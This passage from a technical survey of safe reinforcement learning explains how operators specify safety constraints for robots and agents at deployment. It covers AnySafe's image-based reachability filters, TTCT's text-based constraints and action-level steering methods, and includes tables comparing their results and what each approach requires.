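Another way to improve the search is to organise the space of policies first. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (Li, Rozada and Ribeiro, 2026) trains a model that compresses samples of a policy's behaviour into a vector, so that policies with similar returns have nearby vectors. Gradient search over these vectors can then find a policy that meets constraints absent from training. The model needs recorded returns for every reward during training, so it can handle a new limit on a known cost but not a new cost function.

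### Showing the robot an image of the failure

Some failures are hard to write down as a cost. For example, a person may know which arrangement of objects on a table is unacceptable but be unable to describe it in coordinates. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo, et al., 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with a photograph of the forbidden outcome.

AnySafe builds on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory. A margin ℓ measures how far a state is from failure, and a path is worth its lowest margin. A path with margins 0.8, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6 is therefore worth −0.1. The value V(x) of a state x is the worst margin that lies ahead if the robot acts as safely as possible. AnySafe computes it with the feasibility equation that PROCO uses, reversing the sign so that low values mean danger. Unlike the reachability method BCRL, AnySafe has no cost budget, so a single failure makes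 a path unsafe.

The state x comes from a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how they change with each action. The filter trains entirely on the world model's predictions, so the robot never has to fail physically to learn V.

#### How the image becomes a constraint

The same encoder turns the user's photograph into a state x_c, and the margin is the negative similarity between x and x_c. Raw similarity in the world model works poorly, so AnySafe adds a small network, the projector, trained on labelled pairs of images to make similarity reflect the distance relevant to safety. V takes x_c as an input, and during training x_c comes from a random image in the dataset, so the filter learns to treat any recorded scene as a possible failure.

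A threshold δ determines how similar a scene has to be to count as a failure. Users label pairs of images that show the same failure, and conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the data, chooses δ so that

P(the margin is at most δ, given that the two images show the same failure) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.1, the filter may still miss up to one in ten such pairs. The guarantee covers the similarity measure, not V, which has its own errors.

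At deployment, another controller or a person proposes each action. The filter predicts the next state and allows the action if V exceeds δ at that state; otherwise it substitutes its own safest action. This separates the task from the constraint, so the filter needs no multiplier and no reward.

#### A simulated car and a real arm

Agrawal and colleagues first used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must stay out of a circle with a 0.5-metre radius. They tested AnySafe with 50 constraint images, and the fixed filter with one circle in the middle. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states. The last column shows how often the car stayed safe when it started from 250 positions where staying safe was possible.

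| Filter | Adapts to a new constraint | Balanced accuracy | Stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact positions | Yes | 0.964 | 98.8% |
| Trained on images, one fixed constraint | No | 0.965 | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | Yes | 0.942 | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | Yes | 0.755 | 83.6% |

Adapting to any constraint thus reduced performance only slightly in this simple environment, but AnySafe failed from 7.6% of the starting positions where a safe path existed.

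The physical test used a Franka robot arm that sweeps small objects across a table with a brush. The world model was trained on 1,300 recorded trajectories, 1,000 of them random movements, and the projector on 300 labelled ones. Agrawal and colleagues recorded 30 trajectories that swept objects close to a forbidden region shown in a photograph, then replayed them with the filter switched on. They report that the objects came closer than the threshold less than 2% of the time. A baseline with three fixed filters, each for one region, had a lower success rate. When the photograph showed a region between two of the three, AnySafe detected the danger, but none of the fixed filters did.

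These tests all vary where something must not happen. The projector learned similarity from the objects' positions, so given a photograph of a spilled drink, it would probably not identify the spill as the problem. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the constraint image resembles scenes the world model was trained on, so a failure missing from the recordings is a problem here too, as it is when z_C is zero.

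*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026) points out that a world model's encoder can learn to predict its own next state well while discarding information that matters for control. A projector on top of a frozen world model, as in AnySafe, cannot recover that information. The alternatives are to include safety labels in the world model's training or to add a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, but both require someone to know the kind of danger in advance.

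### Constraints in words

People can specify a constraint most easily by writing it as a sentence. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) replace the hand-written cost function with TTCT (Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator), which handles rules about a whole episode, such as not touching lava more than three times or not driving after drinking wine.

TTCT learns from recorded pairs of a written rule and a trajectory that violates it. A language model turns the rule into a vector, and a transformer does the same for the trajectory. Training brings the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. It also keeps the rule's vector away from the vector for the part of the trajectory before the violation. TTCT predicts a violation when the vectors for a new trajectory and a rule are close enough.

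An agent that receives a cost only at the moment of violation has trouble learning which earlier steps led to the violation. TTCT therefore predicts a total cost for the episode and divides it among the steps before the violation, giving more to steps whose vectors are closer to the vector of the sentence stating the rule. If the rule forbids touching lava after grass, stepping on the grass can carry some cost before the agent reaches the lava.

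The policy takes the sentence as an input and learns by trial and error. In a grid world and in three-dimensional navigation, Dong and colleagues report violation rates up to four times lower than with the true cost function, at comparable reward. TTCT gave the agent a signal at every step, while the true cost function gave one only rarely, so the lower rates do not mean that TTCT represents the rules more accurately.

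They also report that the trained agents adapt to environments with shifted constraints without fine-tuning. This is zero-shot in the sense used for offline methods, but the earlier training is not offline. The translator needs recorded violations of each kind of rule, and the policy needs an environment where it can make mistakes.

### What the operator has to supply

| Approach | Supplied at deployment | Learned beforehand | Can allow some cost |
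|---|---|---|---|
| λ search with FB | Formula or labelled states, and a limit | FB, from unlabelled records | Yes |
| FB-safe | Formula or labelled states, and a limit | FB, from unlabelled records | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Feature weights and a threshold | Source policies, by trial and error | Yes |
| Soft FB | Function of the states and actions visited | Soft FB, from unlabelled records | Yes |
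| AnySafe | Image | World model, projector and filter, from records and labels | No |
| TTCT | Sentence | Translator from violations, policy by trial and error | Yes |

A formula is the most precise way to specify the cost function. The operator can apply it to every recorded state, which catches rare violations that a sample could miss, but the state has to contain the quantities the formula uses. For example, a rule about distance to the school works if the records include the robot's position.

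Robots that learn from demonstrations can also apply a cost formula directly to the actions they are about to take. *CS-Pi* (2026) gives the example of an arm opening a drawer beside a wine glass. The method searches for actions that avoid the glass and are still likely under the trained policy. Sampling actions until one is safe would preserve the policy's behaviour, but would take 100 attempts on average if only 1% are safe. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) instead adjusts the random input from which the policy generates its actions. These methods check a short sequence of planned movements. Unlike a successor measure or the function V, they do not account for what happens afterwards, so they could let a robot enter a state from which it can no longer stop.

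Labelled states are useful when people can recognise unsafe states but cannot write down a rule for them. A random sample may contain few or no unsafe states, so the operator may search for them deliberately. If 0.1% of the records are unsafe and the operator labels 50 unsafe and 50 safe states, a plain average over these labels makes z_C, and every predicted cost, about 500 times too large. The operator can correct this by averaging B over the unsafe states and multiplying by their true share of the dataset, but this requires a reliable estimate of that share.

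Specifying the cost function with an image takes the least effort, but one photograph does not show which of its features is forbidden, so the choice depends on how the projector was trained. A sentence can name the feature, and with FB, a language model could turn that sentence into a program that labels the recorded states, as in Xue and colleagues' method. The operator could then compute z_C from the labels. Min mentions natural-language constraints as future work.

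Some rules have no z_C because they depend on what the agent did earlier, while C(s) depends only on the current state. For example, touching lava breaks the rule "don't touch lava after grass" only if the agent has already touched grass. Adding a marker to the state that records whether the agent has touched grass would solve this, but the marker must be there when F and B are trained, so someone must anticipate that kind of rule before deployment.
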